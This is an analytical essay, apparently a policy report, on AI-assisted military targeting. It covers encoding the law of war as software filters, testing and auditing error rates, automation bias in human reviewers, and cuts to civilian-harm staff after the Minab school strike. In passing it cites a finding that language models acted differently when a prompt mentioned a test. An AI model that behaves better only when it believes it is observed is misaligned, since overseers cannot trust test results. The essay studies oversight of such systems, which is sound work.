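Even with perfect records, parts of the law would be difficult to write as rules. To apply the rules above on when a hospital loses protection, for example, a program would need a definition of harmful use. Under the First Geneva Convention, a military hospital doesn't lose its protection because its staff carry weapons to defend themselves and their patients, or because rifles taken from the wounded are still in the building. If an image-recognition model detected rifles at the door, they might not be evidence of harmful use. Software can still enforce the procedure. It could keep a hospital on the no-strike list until somebody had entered the evidence, the time of the warning and the deadline, and the deadline had passed.

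A dual-use site such as a power station may have a civilian category code, with its military use noted only in a remark. A filter that matched codes might block a lawful target, while one that treated the remark as decisive might allow an attack that cuts off a hospital's electricity. Whether the station makes an effective contribution to military action is a judgement that depends on the particular war and can change from week to week. The filter would therefore be most useful if it referred the case for human review, with a list of the hospitals and water pumps that depend on the station.

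Proportionality is the hardest restriction to encode. Arkin's governor was supposed to ensure it, but *Landscape of Machine Implemented Ethics* concludes that no known governor could make the necessary inference. To compare expected civilian deaths with military advantage, a program needs an exchange rate between them, and the law doesn't provide one. If a designer allows one expected death for every ten points of military advantage, a rocket store worth 50 points has a limit of five deaths. If an officer then decides that the enemy will use the rockets tomorrow and raises the score to 80, the limit becomes eight. The program's arithmetic is correct, but the limit depends on the officer's score and the designer's exchange rate.

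Doubt is easier to encode, though only in part. A program can't measure whether a reasonable commander would be in doubt, but it can treat missing dates, single sources and contradictory records as signs of doubt. These signs fail when the evidence is recent and plentiful but wrong. Their advantage over human judgement is that they don't depend on anyone feeling unsure. The staff who handled the Minab site may have had no doubts, but a filter would still have referred it because nobody had recently confirmed its use.

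### Whether blocking the clear cases is enough

Critics of encoded law argue that terms such as "excessive" and "effective contribution" can't be reduced to rules because their meaning depends on circumstances that no drafter can list in advance. The Pentagon's *Law of War Manual*, as quoted in Banner and Backbone's *Geneva's Empty KILLER ROBOT Mandate, Ongoing Wars, Palantir in the Spotlight*, also says that the rules on attacks "impose obligations on persons". A commander therefore can't meet those obligations by citing a program's approval.

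Scholz and Galliott's minimal approach suggests that software doesn't have to decide hard cases. It can block a strike on a working hospital that is on the no-strike list, refer a strike on a power station for human review, and leave proportionality to a commander and a lawyer. On this view, the vagueness of "excessive" civilian harm is not a reason to leave out the hospital rule.

The reply is right about the law but weaker on the facts, because software can recognize a clear case only if the record is clear. The embassy in Belgrade, the functioning hospital in Kunduz and the primary school in Minab were all clearly off limits, but the people involved didn't know what they were attacking. A filter that blocked only clear matches would probably have missed the embassy and the school. A filter that referred every building without recent evidence of military use would have been much more likely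 to catch the school.

Referral is limited by how much time reviewers have. CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* describes the first day's total of more than 1,000 targets in Iran as ten times what was possible before Maven. If a filter referred 30 per cent of 1,000 targets and a proper check took an hour, the checks would take 300 hours, or two and a half days for ten reviewers working 12-hour shifts. If the commander allowed only one shift, the reviewers would have 24 minutes for each case, and they might spend it rereading the record that caused the referral. The commander could instead add reviewers, postpone the doubtful targets or strike only those that had passed. The filter protects civilians in the referred buildings only if the attacks wait for the review.

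## Testing and auditing whether the restrictions hold

To find out how often its software restrictions fail, a force has to test the software, the data and the staff against places whose real use the testers already know. It can't work out the failure rate from the design, because even a filter that works exactly as specified can let a school through as a target if the evidence is false. A month without reported errors also proves little, since a strike on the wrong building may go unreported.

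### Four measures

In a hypothetical test, testers assemble 1,000 sites, of which 200 are protected and 800 are lawful military targets. The AI system recommends attacking 540 of them, including 40 protected sites. A filter then blocks 36 of those 40 protected sites and 50 of the 500 lawful targets. In a separate audit, also hypothetical, analysts check 300 database entries and find that 18 are out of date.

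| Measure | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Protected sites wrongly recommended | Protected sites recommended ÷ protected sites in the test | 40 of 200, or 20% |
| Errors the filter stops | Protected sites stopped ÷ protected sites recommended | 36 of 40, or 90% |
| False alarms | Lawful targets stopped ÷ lawful targets recommended | 50 of 500, or 10% |
| Stale entries | Outdated entries ÷ entries audited | 18 of 300, or 6% |

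The filter's success rate means little without its false alarm rate, because a filter that stopped every target would catch every error. It also matters whether "stopped" means blocked or referred to a person, who might still approve the target.

A careless or self-interested choice of denominator can make the same result look much better. This system recommended one in five protected sites as targets, but its maker could truthfully say that 93 per cent of its recommendations were lawful. The reported 90 per cent accuracy of Israel's Lavender system is hard to interpret for the same reason.

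### Test sets and planted sites

A useful test set has a much higher proportion of hard cases than the country as a whole, such as schools beside bases, barracks that have become clinics, and hospitals that appear twice in the database. If testers drew sites at random from the whole country, most of the protected ones would be schools on ordinary streets, and the system could score well without being tested on a case like Minab.

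Suppose the system wrongly recommends 20 per cent of the hard cases as targets and 1 per cent of the other protected sites. If half the protected sites in the test are hard cases, the overall error rate is 10.5 per cent. If only 5 per cent of the country's protected sites are hard cases, the rate for the country is about 2 per cent. Testers should report the two groups separately, because a planner working on targets around a naval base needs to know the 20 per cent error rate for hard cases.

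Testers also need a source for each site's real status that is independent of the database the system uses. Otherwise, a system that recommends a school as a target would pass the test if the database wrongly listed the school as a barracks. The test requests should look like everyday planning requests, because Chupilkin found that language models became much less willing to start a war when a prompt mentioned a test.

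In an exercise, testers can examine the staff and the software together. They invent a school, enter it in the exercise database as a barracks, and leave signs of its real use where a careful analyst could find them, such as a playground in the latest photograph. The staff know they are in an exercise but not that it contains planted sites. Suppose the testers plant 40 such schools. The system recommends 30 of them as targets, and the filter refers 18 of those to reviewers, who are hurried and approve 10. The commander receives 22 schools as proposed targets, including the 12 that the filter missed. A test of the filter alone would have counted the 10 approved schools as successes, because the filter had referred them for review.

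Airports test screeners in a similar way, by inserting images of weapons into X-ray pictures of real luggage. The method is more limited in a headquarters because people may check more carefully in an exercise than they would several days into a war. Planted records also have to stay out of the live database, where an invented barracks at real coordinates could be targeted.

### Auditing the records

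A system test doesn't show how many of the records for the next war are wrong, but auditors can estimate this by checking a random sample of entries against recent imagery and open sources such as maps, business listings and school websites. The sample needs to be random because analysts choosing the entries themselves would probably pick places they knew well, where the records are likely to be better.

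In the example, 6 per cent of the 300 sampled entries were stale, so the true rate is plausibly between about 3 and 9 per cent. In a database of 20,000 similar entries, that means roughly 600 to 1,800 stale ones. At an hour per entry, the audit takes 300 hours, compared with 20,000 to check everything.

Auditors should sample target records as well as no-strike entries, because a target record that still lists a school as a barracks is more dangerous than a mistaken no-strike entry. Neither sample will contain a school that is missing from both sets of records, so auditors also need an outside source. If an education directory lists 500 schools in a province and the no-strike list has 350 of them, the list covers about 70 per cent. The real coverage could be lower, since the directory may also omit small village schools that are missing from the list.

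### Retesting and logs

A test result applies to one version of a system. The Pentagon's decision to replace Claude inside Maven is an obvious reason to test again, but smaller changes can do as much damage. A reworded prompt could make a model's summaries leave out doubts about a building's use, and a new data feed could add old records with new dates.

After each change to the model, data or prompt, testers can run the same cases on the old and new versions and examine every site whose result changed. An update that corrects 12 errors and introduces five reduces the total, but all five new errors could involve clinics inside military compounds. Testers also need some cases that the developers never see, because repeatedly adjusting the system to the same cases can raise its score without improving its performance on others.

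Logs help investigators to reconstruct a recommendation afterwards. A useful log would record:

- the versions of the model, the prompt and the lists;
- the source records, with the date on which somebody last observed the site;
- the system's original output, and every warning that appeared with it;
- who approved the target, when, and at which coordinates.

A language model can answer the same request differently the second time, so running it again can't replace a log. For Minab, a log of this kind could settle whether planners saw a warning about the school and, if so, who dismissed it. Public accounts conflict on this. Supervisors could also use logs to spot cursory reviews before anything goes wrong. For example, reviewers who spend an average of 20 seconds on each referred target probably aren't checking much.

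### What a clean test proves

Suppose a system goes through *n* independent tests without an error. If its true error rate is *p*, the chance of such a clean run is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. To find the highest error rate that is still reasonably compatible with the result, statisticians usually set that chance at 5 per cent:

*(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/n*

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is very close to −3. The result is a 95 per cent upper bound.

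| Tests without an error | Upper bound on the error rate | Errors this allows per 1,000 targets |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | About 10% | 100 |
| 300 | 1% | 10 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 1 |

A system that makes one mistake in every 100 cases would still pass 300 tests without an error about one time in 20. A single failure raises the upper bound on the error rate to about 4.7/*n*, so one error in 3,000 tests leaves it at 0.16 per cent. The true rate may be much lower than the bound, or even zero, but a commander who has only the test result can't rule out a rate as high as the bound. Even a bound of 0.1 per cent allows for about 13 errors in a campaign of 13,000 targets, roughly the American total for the first 38 days in Iran.

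The rule assumes that the tests are independent, but three hundred photographs of ten schools are not independent tests. If the system gets each school either always right or always wrong, the photographs amount to ten tests, and the bound is about 26 per cent.

The figures per 1,000 targets apply only if the test cases resemble the system's real nominations. If all 300 were protected sites, the 1 per cent bound applies only to protected sites. Among 1,000 nominations that included 20 protected places, a 1 per cent miss rate would produce 0.2 errors on average. Testing on protected sites is much more efficient, because at that proportion testers would need 15,000 ordinary nominations to include 300 protected places. But they would then also need audits to estimate how many protected places are among the nominations. A test with no errors on sites in one country is also weak evidence about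 another country with different buildings and worse records.

### Why three checks may be little better than one

Suppose a force has wrongly proposed 1,000 protected places as targets, and each goes through a software filter, an analyst and a final reviewer. Each check misses 10 per cent of errors. If the misses are independent, 100 errors get past the filter, ten get past the analyst and one gets past the reviewer, so the three checks together miss 0.1 per cent.

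If 200 of the 1,000 errors are in a database record that all three checks rely on, all 200 get through. The checks work as before on the other 800 and miss 0.8 of them on average. The total is then about 201, or 20 per cent, which is about 200 times as many as in the independent case.

Making the checks more careful hardly helps. If each missed only 5 per cent of the ordinary errors, the total would fall from 200.8 to 200.1. A fourth check that relied on the same record would catch none of the 200. But a check that used a different source, such as a recent photograph, and caught half of them would save 100 places.

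Testers can miss the problem if they test the checks one at a time. Each check now misses 280 of the 1,000 errors, or 28 per cent. Multiplying the three rates together suggests that 2.2 per cent of errors would get through all three checks, about a ninth of the true figure. To measure the true figure, testers have to send errors through all three checks in sequence, and some of those errors must be in the shared records, as the embassy's old address was before the Belgrade bombing.

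Putting more work on one platform could make shared errors more common. The Pentagon's AI chief said Maven had replaced "six, eight, ten" systems for analysing data, according to Defense One's *Maven is becoming the Pentagon’s everything app* (2026). Staff save time if they no longer have to copy information between programs, but they may also have lost some chances to notice discrepancies between records if the older systems drew on different data.

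### Legal review of new weapons

Under Article 36 of Additional Protocol I, a state that studies, develops, acquires or adopts a new weapon, means or method of warfare must determine whether international law would prohibit its use in some or all circumstances. The article doesn't bind the United States, which never ratified the Protocol, but the Pentagon reviews new weapons under its own policy.

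Lawyers disagree about whether Article 36 covers software that only recommends targets. Those who say it doesn't argue that a recommendation injures nobody and a person still decides. They add that if a ranking tool needs a weapons review, it is hard to say why a map or a spreadsheet doesn't. Those who say it does argue that "method of warfare" is a broad term, and that a tool that influences which buildings a force attacks may matter more to civilians than the choice between two bombs. The argument for coverage seems stronger for a system that nominates targets, but it is much weaker for one that formats reports.

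In *Lessons Learned from the Minab School Strike* (Völkerrechtsblog, 2026), Natali Gbele, a doctoral researcher at LMU Munich, argues that the Article 57 duty to verify a target covers the whole targeting process, so commanders must also assess whether the AI systems in that process are reliable. Unlike a review before adoption, this duty applies to every attack. It also applies whether or not the software counts as a weapon, so her argument avoids that dispute.

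A commander in the middle of an air campaign can't run 3,000 tests. At most, they can reasonably ask for existing results and check whether those apply to the current version and to this country. So Gbele's duty works only if somebody has already done the testing, which is a good reason to require a review in advance, whatever Article 36 means.

An Article 36 review would also provide only limited evidence that the restrictions hold. Reviewers assess whether the law would prohibit the system's use, but the treaty sets no acceptable error rate, so software that sometimes recommends a school as a target could pass if its intended use was lawful. States don't have to publish their reviews. If the software changes every few weeks, reviewers must also decide which changes are large enough to require a new review.

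### What Pentagon testers and auditors have published

The Pentagon's Director of Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E) oversees tests of major systems in realistic conditions and reports to Congress. It had 173 systems on its oversight list at the end of September 2025. DOT&E's *FY 2025 Annual Report* (2026) has chapters on the Tomahawk missile and several command systems, including the one used in air operations centres, but its table of contents lists none on Maven.

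In the report, DOT&E judged the testing adequate in 16 of 26 evaluations, partly adequate in six and inadequate in four. Testing fell short partly because some systems went to units before operational testing and some tested versions didn't represent the ones in the field. Both problems are likely with software that the military adopts quickly and updates often. DOT&E also wants testers to measure operators' workload, fatigue and frustration as AI spreads, which would help show how well people review a long queue of referred targets.

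DOT&E judges systems on whether they are effective, suitable, survivable and lethal. Compliance with a no-strike list isn't a separate criterion, so DOT&E would assess it only if a test plan treated it as part of the mission.

A Pentagon memo of 9 March 2026 set a deadline of 30 September, the end of the fiscal year, for making Maven a formal program of record, DefenseScoop reported. By September, every US combatant command was using it, according to Defense One.

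The department's inspector general has examined Maven at least twice. According to C4ISRNET (2022), the earlier evaluation's recommendations concerned how AI contracts were monitored and how the team bought technology. Both are sensible things to audit, but auditing them doesn't measure how often the software was wrong.

The later evaluation examined how the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, which supplies satellite imagery, had integrated Maven. The Defense Department's inspector general issued it on 10 February 2026, 18 days before the strike on Minab. It is classified, and according to the inspector general's website, no redacted version is available. The public entry for the report, *Joint Evaluation of the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency’s Integration of Maven*, lists one recommendation, which is still open. Its text is withheld, so it could concern anything from target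 records to staff training.

*The DoD Should Standardize Terminology for Targeting*, a classified companion from the Department of Defense OIG, contains two recommendations. If commands use the same targeting terms differently, a programmer who writes those terms into software will get the rule wrong for some commands.

On 29 June, the Department of War's inspector general began checking the status of open recommendations on AI, including the one on Maven (*Follow-up Evaluation on Artificial Intelligence Recommendations*, 2026). This may establish whether officials acted on the advice, but it isn't a new test of the software. In another evaluation, the inspector general examines whether forces followed the six-phase targeting cycle in US Southern Command's area, which covers Latin America and the Caribbean. An audit like this can find skipped steps, but it won't necessarily show whether the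 steps catch mistakes.

None of these public documents reports how often Maven recommends a protected site, how many errors its checks stop or what share of its records is out of date. The best-known accuracy figure for Maven is still the one for recognising tanks, which Bloomberg reported in 2024. It is reasonable to keep individual test sites and particular weaknesses secret, because an enemy could exploit them. It is harder to see what an enemy would gain from knowing the number of tests, the date of the latest one or the upper bound on the error rate. With those figures, Congress could at least ask whether the testing was adequate.

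### Corrections after a strike

Post-strike assessments can also reveal errors, but they usually focus on hits and damage, so they can miss a misidentified target. If the target file lists a school as a depot and the missile destroys the building, analysts may record a success. To discover the mistake, they have to re-examine what the building was and consider reports from residents, hospitals, aid groups and journalists.

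A correction should then cover more than the one record. After Minab, analysts could search for every building that had once been part of a military base and now had its own wall or entrance. They could also add the case to the set used to test later versions of the software. After Kunduz, the US command in Afghanistan approved a review of every strike on a building, which would have supplied similar cases.

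The Pentagon has since reduced its capacity to do this work. Stars and Stripes (2026) reported that the Pentagon's inspector general found officials had effectively been shutting down parts of the 2022 action plan on civilian harm. The department had made progress until early 2025, but funding for parts of the plan ended even though Hegseth never announced a decision on proposals to change it. Department of War OIG (2026) addressed its recommendations to the Pentagon's policy office and the Joint Staff and classed all of them as unresolved, meaning that management had not agreed to carry them out or had not proposed any action.

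A database for tracking civilian harm was among the things that lost funding. On the day the report came out, the top US commander for the war in Iran said the United States had no means to corroborate reports of strikes on hospitals and schools. The Intercept (2026) points out that the database could have been used to do so. A former head of harm assessments at the Pentagon's civilian protection centre called the report a "whitewash" that understated the damage to the centre. If a force can't investigate reports of errors, a low count of confirmed errors is poor evidence that its checks work.

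Britain also appears to have gaps. The UK Ministry of Defence's summary of an internal study, *UK MOD Civilian Harm Mitigation and Response (CHMR) Baseline Study 2024/25* (2026), describes the ministry's legal obligations as embedded in how it plans and conducts operations. According to the campaign group Ceasefire, the summary's recommendations include systems to track civilian harm and allegations, formal investigation procedures and more use of open sources after strikes.

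In the study of more than 2,000 incidents that Crootof cites, the success rate of special operations missions rose as their rate of civilian harm fell. That gives some reason to doubt that this work would take effort away from fighting, as commanders may worry. Better intelligence could explain both trends, so the study doesn't prove that investigating mistakes helps missions succeed. But a missile that hits a school because planners mistook it for a military target also fails to achieve its military purpose.

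## Human review and the rules that require it

American and Israeli officials both say that a person approves every attack that AI recommends. How much this protects civilians depends on what that person can find out and do before approving. A reviewer might remember driving past the building, telephone somebody in the town, or ask why a supposed barracks has a football pitch. But a reviewer who approves an attack just because the system's summary seems sensible adds no information to the decision.

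### What a reviewer needs

Time is the easiest condition to measure. A reviewer can confirm in one minute that a file is complete, but needs much longer to open the records behind it, compare old and new photographs, and search a map for the building's name.

Extra time helps a reviewer little if all their information comes from the system under review. After an hour studying a false record, they may be more confident but no better informed. The reviewer therefore needs at least one source the system didn't use, such as a new image, a local business directory or a colleague who knows the town.

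Reviewers also have to be competent to judge what they see. They need to know how schools and barracks differ when seen from above, and what the software has and hasn't checked. Some Central Command staff reportedly misunderstood what Maven had checked.

A reviewer who finds a problem must be able to stop the attack. The intelligence officer who doubted the Belgrade target had no authority to do so and could only make telephone calls. A reviewer should be able to put a target on hold without anyone else's approval, and only a named senior officer who has read the reviewer's reasons should be able to lift the hold.

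Finally, putting a target on hold must not damage the reviewer's career. If an analyst holds ten targets and nine turn out to be lawful, the tenth hold may have saved a clinic, but colleagues will notice the nine delays by the next morning. A wrongly approved target may not come to light for months. Commanders can counter this by treating a well-documented hold as good work even when the target proves lawful. The Israeli officer who complained of constant pressure for more targets described the opposite incentive.

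### Experiments on following a machine's advice

Automation bias leads to errors of commission, in which people act on wrong advice, and errors of omission, in which they fail to act because the machine gave no warning. Most of the experimental evidence concerns errors of commission.

*Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (Holbrook, Holman and colleagues, 2024) reports an experiment on how people respond to AI advice in a simulated drone mission. Participants saw eight images for about two-thirds of a second each, marked with a symbol for enemies or for civilians. One image then reappeared without its symbol, and participants had to recall which symbol it had carried. A robot agreed or disagreed with their answer at random, and they could change the answer before deciding whether to fire a missile. The researchers had reminded them that mistakes could kill children,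 and the robot had introduced itself as fallible.

| | Laboratory experiment | Online experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 135 | 423 |
| First answers that were right | 72.1% | 65.0% |
| Answers reversed when the robot disagreed | 58.3% | 67.3% |
| Final answers that were right when the robot disagreed | 53.8% | 41.3% |

Most first answers were right and the robot disagreed at random, so most of its disagreements were wrong. Participants in the online experiment would have done better to ignore it, and after it disagreed they did worse than a coin toss. Making the robot humanlike made only a small difference. When the machine gave its answer in a plain text box, which is closer to what an analyst sees, people still reversed 65.1 per cent of their answers.

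When the robot agreed with participants, those who kept their first answer became about 16 points more confident on a 100-point scale, even though its agreement was no evidence that they were right. An analyst could similarly become more confident when software agrees with them because both relied on the same old record.

Holbrook and colleagues didn't test soldiers, and they stress that the task was nothing like real military identification. It tested memory under uncertainty, and participants had no way to check their answers. These differences limit what can be predicted from the percentages, but the task resembles the position of a reviewer who has only the system's identification of a building to go on.

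In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, Horowitz and Kahn (2023) used a much larger sample of 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Participants had up to ten seconds to decide whether a partly hidden aircraft was friendly or hostile. They then received advice that was randomly right or wrong, and were told it came from either an AI algorithm or a human analyst. People with the least background in AI had an estimated 20 per cent chance of switching their answer after AI advice. The chance rose to 25 per cent for those with a moderate background and fell to 16 per cent for those with the most.

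The curve suggests that a little familiarity with AI can make people more willing to rely on it. But it counts switches to both right and wrong answers, so it measures reliance, not error. Few people were at the expert end, and only 25 of the roughly 9,000 answered both knowledge questions correctly. People also switched more often when the task was harder, which is a concern for human review of difficult cases.

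In May 2025, researchers gave the same test to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, compared them with 702 members of the public of similar age and education from the earlier survey. In the easier rounds, where participants could check the aircraft against a guide, cadets switched to a wrong AI answer in 3.9 per cent of trials and the public in 9.0 per cent. Those percentages include trials in which the advice was right; when only trials with wrong advice were counted, and differences such as skill at the task were adjusted for, the estimates were 8.3 per cent for cadets and 18.2 per cent for the public.

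This is encouraging, and evidence from people with military training is rare. Cadets also switched nearly twice as often when the adviser, human or AI, was described as thoroughly tested, while the description made little difference to the public. The cadets' response is sensible if the description is true, but an exaggerated claim about testing could mislead trained officers more than other people.

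The comparison has weaknesses. The public took the test in 2022, three years before the cadets, and fewer than half of the cadets invited took part. Cadets aren't experienced targeting officers, and the experiment didn't reproduce the conditions several days into a war. It also couldn't measure errors of omission, the kind Bloomberg's account of Central Command describes.

Kahn and colleagues also report that both groups rejected correct advice about 45 per cent of the time, but this figure probably overstates their distrust. Cadets were counted as rejecting correct advice in 229 of 516 trials, although only about half of the 516 can have included correct advice. The count therefore seems to include many people who kept their first answer because the machine agreed with it.

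The large gap between these results and Holbrook's may come mainly from differences between the tasks. The cadets could look at the aircraft's wings and tail again, whereas Holbrook's participants couldn't recover the missing symbol. If that explains much of the gap, giving reviewers something to check for themselves may matter more than warning them not to trust machines. The percentages aren't directly comparable, though, because Holbrook's cover only cases in which the machine disagreed.

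People seem warier of a machine's moral advice. In *Robots in the moral loop*, a 2025 field study of AI advisers in military ethical decisions, participants often questioned whether a computer could understand right and wrong, and none mentioned following its advice blindly. But people may not notice or admit that they have deferred to a machine. The mistake at Minab was also factual, and an officer might rely on software to identify whether a building is a school even if they would never let it decide whether to bomb one.

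More reliable software may make reviewers less alert. Kahn and colleagues cite a research review that found people made more automation-bias errors with consistently accurate aids than with aids whose accuracy varied. If a system is right 199 times in a row, its reviewer gets used to approving quickly.

Ignoring a machine can be just as dangerous as trusting one. Kahn and colleagues write that the combat system on the USS *Vincennes* correctly identified the Iranian airliner as civilian and the crew overruled it, but Crootof writes that the system had labelled the plane a fighter. Whether the disaster is a warning against ignoring machines or against trusting them depends on which account is right.

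### The reported review times for Lavender

The most widely quoted figure for human review comes from Israeli intelligence officers, who told +972 in April 2024 that they spent about 20 seconds on each person Lavender had flagged before authorising an attack, mainly to confirm that the target was a man. Such a check could catch a woman listed by mistake but couldn't establish whether a man belonged to an armed group or had merely shared a telephone with someone who did. At that rate, one person could review the reported 37,000 names in about 206 hours.

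The Israeli military replied that its directives require analysts to verify every target independently, but it did not say how long analysts took to do so.

In a footnote citing a December 2024 Washington Post investigation, Kahn and colleagues also call the claim about review in seconds likely incorrect and say that the use of Lavender reflected the levels of confidence that Israeli commanders had accepted. Both accounts could be true, since a commander can accept a low level of confidence and analysts can then spend seconds on each name. The 20-second figure is a serious allegation from people who say they did the work, not a measured average. Logs of when analysts opened and approved each file would settle the question, but Israel hasn't published any.

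### A time budget for 1,000 targets

All the staffing figures here are invented. Suppose that ten reviewers work a 12-hour shift and have 1,000 targets to check:

*10 reviewers × 12 hours × 60 minutes = 7,200 minutes, or 7.2 minutes per target*

That assumes no time goes to meals, briefings or shift handovers. If these take up a fifth of the time, 5.8 minutes remain per target. If two people must then check every target separately, each has 2.9 minutes.

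A proper check of a building might take 45 minutes: five to read the file, ten to compare old and new images, ten to search maps and websites, ten to look in other intelligence databases, and ten to resolve contradictions and record the result. Without breaks, ten reviewers could do 160 checks in a shift. They would need a little over six shifts to check all 1,000 targets. Finishing in one shift would take 63 reviewers.

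Sixty-three people is a modest number for a major air campaign. Kahn and colleagues cite an earlier study in which 20 people in the 18th Airborne Corps, using Maven, matched the performance of a targeting cell from the 2003 Iraq war that had needed more than 2,000 support staff. If a real campaign saved a tenth as many people, a commander could assign a third of the people saved to review and still keep most of the savings. Finding 63 people with the right skills would be harder, given the shortage of targeting specialists that Shanahan described.

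### Making the review more useful

In triage, reviewers spend most of their time on the most doubtful targets. If they have 120 hours to review 1,000 targets and spend 45 minutes on each of the 100 most doubtful, they have three minutes for each of the other 900. But if software ranks the targets using the same false record that put a school on the list, the school will be among the 900 that get three minutes.

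Reviewers can guard against this by fully checking a random sample of the supposedly easy cases. Checking 20 would take 900 minutes and leave about two minutes for each of the rest. If nine of the 900 easy cases were really protected places, a sample of 20 would have only about an 18 per cent chance of including at least one. Sampling over several weeks can reveal a bad sorting rule, but on the first night it is unlikely to catch a particular school that was wrongly sorted as an easy case.

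A second analyst can work from the raw images and reports without seeing the recommendation. Holbrook and colleagues similarly suggest giving people time to deliberate before they receive the AI's advice, or showing the advice only on request. They cite an experiment on planning healthy meals in which such measures reduced overtrust. But participants in their own research committed to an answer before the robot spoke, and most still abandoned it when the robot disagreed. It would therefore be safer to lock the analyst's first judgement and send any disagreement with the software to a third person than to invite the analyst to reconsider.

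Requiring reviewers to search for civilian use changes what they look for. A reviewer who has to confirm that a compound is a barracks will look for soldiers and vehicles, while one who has to list its possible civilian uses will look for playgrounds, separate gates and a name on a map. The review form should ask where the reviewer searched and what they found, because a box marked "no civilian use found" is easy to tick without looking. Hurried staff may still paste in the same answer for every target, so supervisors would also need to plant test cases.

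**A limit on tempo** caps nominations at the number the available reviewers can check. With ten reviewers and a 45-minute check, the limit would be 160 buildings per shift. A commander who wanted to strike 1,000 on the first day would have to start the checks earlier or find more staff. As with a default-deny filter, the delay would matter little for fixed sites, but a mobile rocket launcher may move or fire while it waits in the queue. A limit also gives the enemy more time to disperse or strike back, so a commander could reasonably want authority to exceed it, provided that somebody records the decision and the reason.

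### Specialists in civilian harm

Until 2025, the Pentagon was building up a staff to do some of this work. In 2018, Congress had required a policy on civilian harm. The Kabul strike of August 2021, which killed ten civilians, and press investigations of other failed strikes added pressure. The 2022 action plan followed. The Pentagon published the policy, DoD Instruction 3000.17, in 2023, according to CIVIC, a group that campaigns to protect civilians in war.

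Just Security's *Congress Can Act Now on U.S. DoD Inspector's Report*, by a member of CIVIC's staff, describes the specialists' work. Some mapped where people lived and which buildings and services they depended on, so that commanders could foresee a strike's effects. Others challenged planners' assumptions, which is close to the required search for civilian use. A third group assessed reports of harm after strikes and passed on the lessons. The policy also calls for a designated official on civilian harm at every operational command.

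CIVIC counted more than 160 of these staff by the end of 2024, and ProPublica puts the number assigned to the mission at around 200. Just Security reports that about 10 per cent remain, and that the Civilian Protection Center of Excellence, which supported the commands, shrank from nearly 40 people to seven. According to a senators' letter published by Senator Luján's office (2026), the department also removed civilian harm specialists from the teams that develop targets and closed the civilian harm office at Joint Special Operations Command.

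Central Command, which ran the air campaign against Iran, went from ten specialists in reducing civilian deaths to one. Its commander, Admiral Cooper, confirmed the figures to a Senate committee but said the other nine were still working to reduce civilian casualties, according to AOL's *Centcom office focused on reducing civilian deaths*. The cut may therefore overstate the loss of expertise. It still matters whether those nine have time set aside to question targets and the authority to put one on hold, or do this alongside other duties.

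In a May 2026 evaluation, the Department of War's Office of Inspector General concluded that the Pentagon had not fully implemented any of the action plan's objectives by the September 2025 deadline. According to Just Security, military officials warned the evaluators that the cuts increased the risk to civilians and to missions. Elbridge Colby, the Pentagon's policy chief, replied that the department was complying with the law because it had named a responsible official and the center still had full-time staff. The inspector general answered that the official must also oversee compliance with the policy and that the law gives the center specific tasks. An office of seven people can't review many of 13,000 targets, even though it satisfies a requirement to have an office.

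The programme was also short of money. A 2024 assessment put its cost at $72.8 million. Congress provided $11.6 million for fiscal year 2026, and the Pentagon's 2027 request appears to contain no dedicated funding.

The effects are easiest to see after strikes. The Intercept (2026) reported that when Airwars tried to send US Southern Command evidence of civilian casualties in Venezuela, it learned that the command had no way to handle such reports. Cooper first told senators that Central Command hadn't looked into public reports of nearly 40 strikes on hospitals and schools in Iran. Five days later, he told a House committee that he and his team had spent the weekend reviewing them and had matched only the Minab school to an American strike and American munitions. That comes close to acknowledging responsibility for Minab, but a weekend is a short time to rule out almost 40 other cases.

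Nobody has shown that a full team would have saved the school. These specialists might have relied on the same database as everyone else, and CIVIC has an interest in emphasising their value. But their job was to ask what civilians were doing near a target, and asking that was the most likely way to discover that the record was wrong.

### The rules in late 2026

Article 57's duty to verify applies whatever software a force uses, but most of the newer rules concern autonomous weapons and cover decision support only partly or not at all:

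| Rule | Status | Does it cover software that only recommends targets? |
|---|---|---|
| DoD Directive 3000.09 | Pentagon policy, under revision since June 2026 | Probably not |
| The Senate's defence bill | Not law | Yes, if the software helps to plan attacks |
| Political Declaration of 2023 | A voluntary commitment | Yes |
| UN instrument on autonomous weapons | States have two years to write it | Probably not |

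The Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* requires rigorous testing and designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". But it excludes autonomous systems "that are not weapon systems", and this exclusion seems to cover Maven, which recommends a target for a person to approve. Software that feeds coordinates directly to a missile unit is arguably part of a weapon system. Without a ruling that it is, the directive requires more testing for a drone that picks its own targets than for a program that proposes a thousand targets for other weapons.

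The January 2023 text may not last, because President Trump signed a memorandum on 5 June 2026 ordering an update. According to the office of Senator Ruben Gallego, a Democrat from Arizona, the memorandum gave the Pentagon 90 days, until early September, and required it to "eliminate unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment". A week after the signing, Gallego (2026) wrote to Hegseth to ask how the Pentagon would protect troops and allies if the new version shortened testing or weakened human judgement.

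Congress could close the gap over decision support. According to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*, the Senate Armed Services Committee's draft of the 2027 defence bill would put the directive's phrase about human judgement into law and apply it to military AI as well as autonomous weapons. The draft would bar the military from using AI to plan attacks without appropriate human judgement, but NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate* points out that it doesn't specify what that judgement would involve. The Pentagon could therefore claim that a 20-second glance was appropriate. A rule requiring at least one independent source per building would be much harder to evade, but also harder to apply to every kind of target.

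The United States launched the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy in 2023, and nearly 60 countries had endorsed it by October 2024. It covers military AI in general. Under one provision, states should train the people who use or approve such systems to understand their limits and "to mitigate the risk of automation bias". Automation bias is the right problem to address, and the West Point results give some reason to think training can help. But the declaration isn't binding, and training doesn't add to the 7.2 minutes a reviewer has.

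UN talks on autonomous weapons take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that restricts arms with excessive or indiscriminate effects. Decisions need consensus, so a few states can block them. Before the review conference of 16 to 20 November 2026, campaigners asked for a one-year mandate to negotiate a binding protocol (Human Rights Watch, *Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat*, 2026). The conference instead gave a group of government experts two years to develop an instrument and recommend whether it should be binding.

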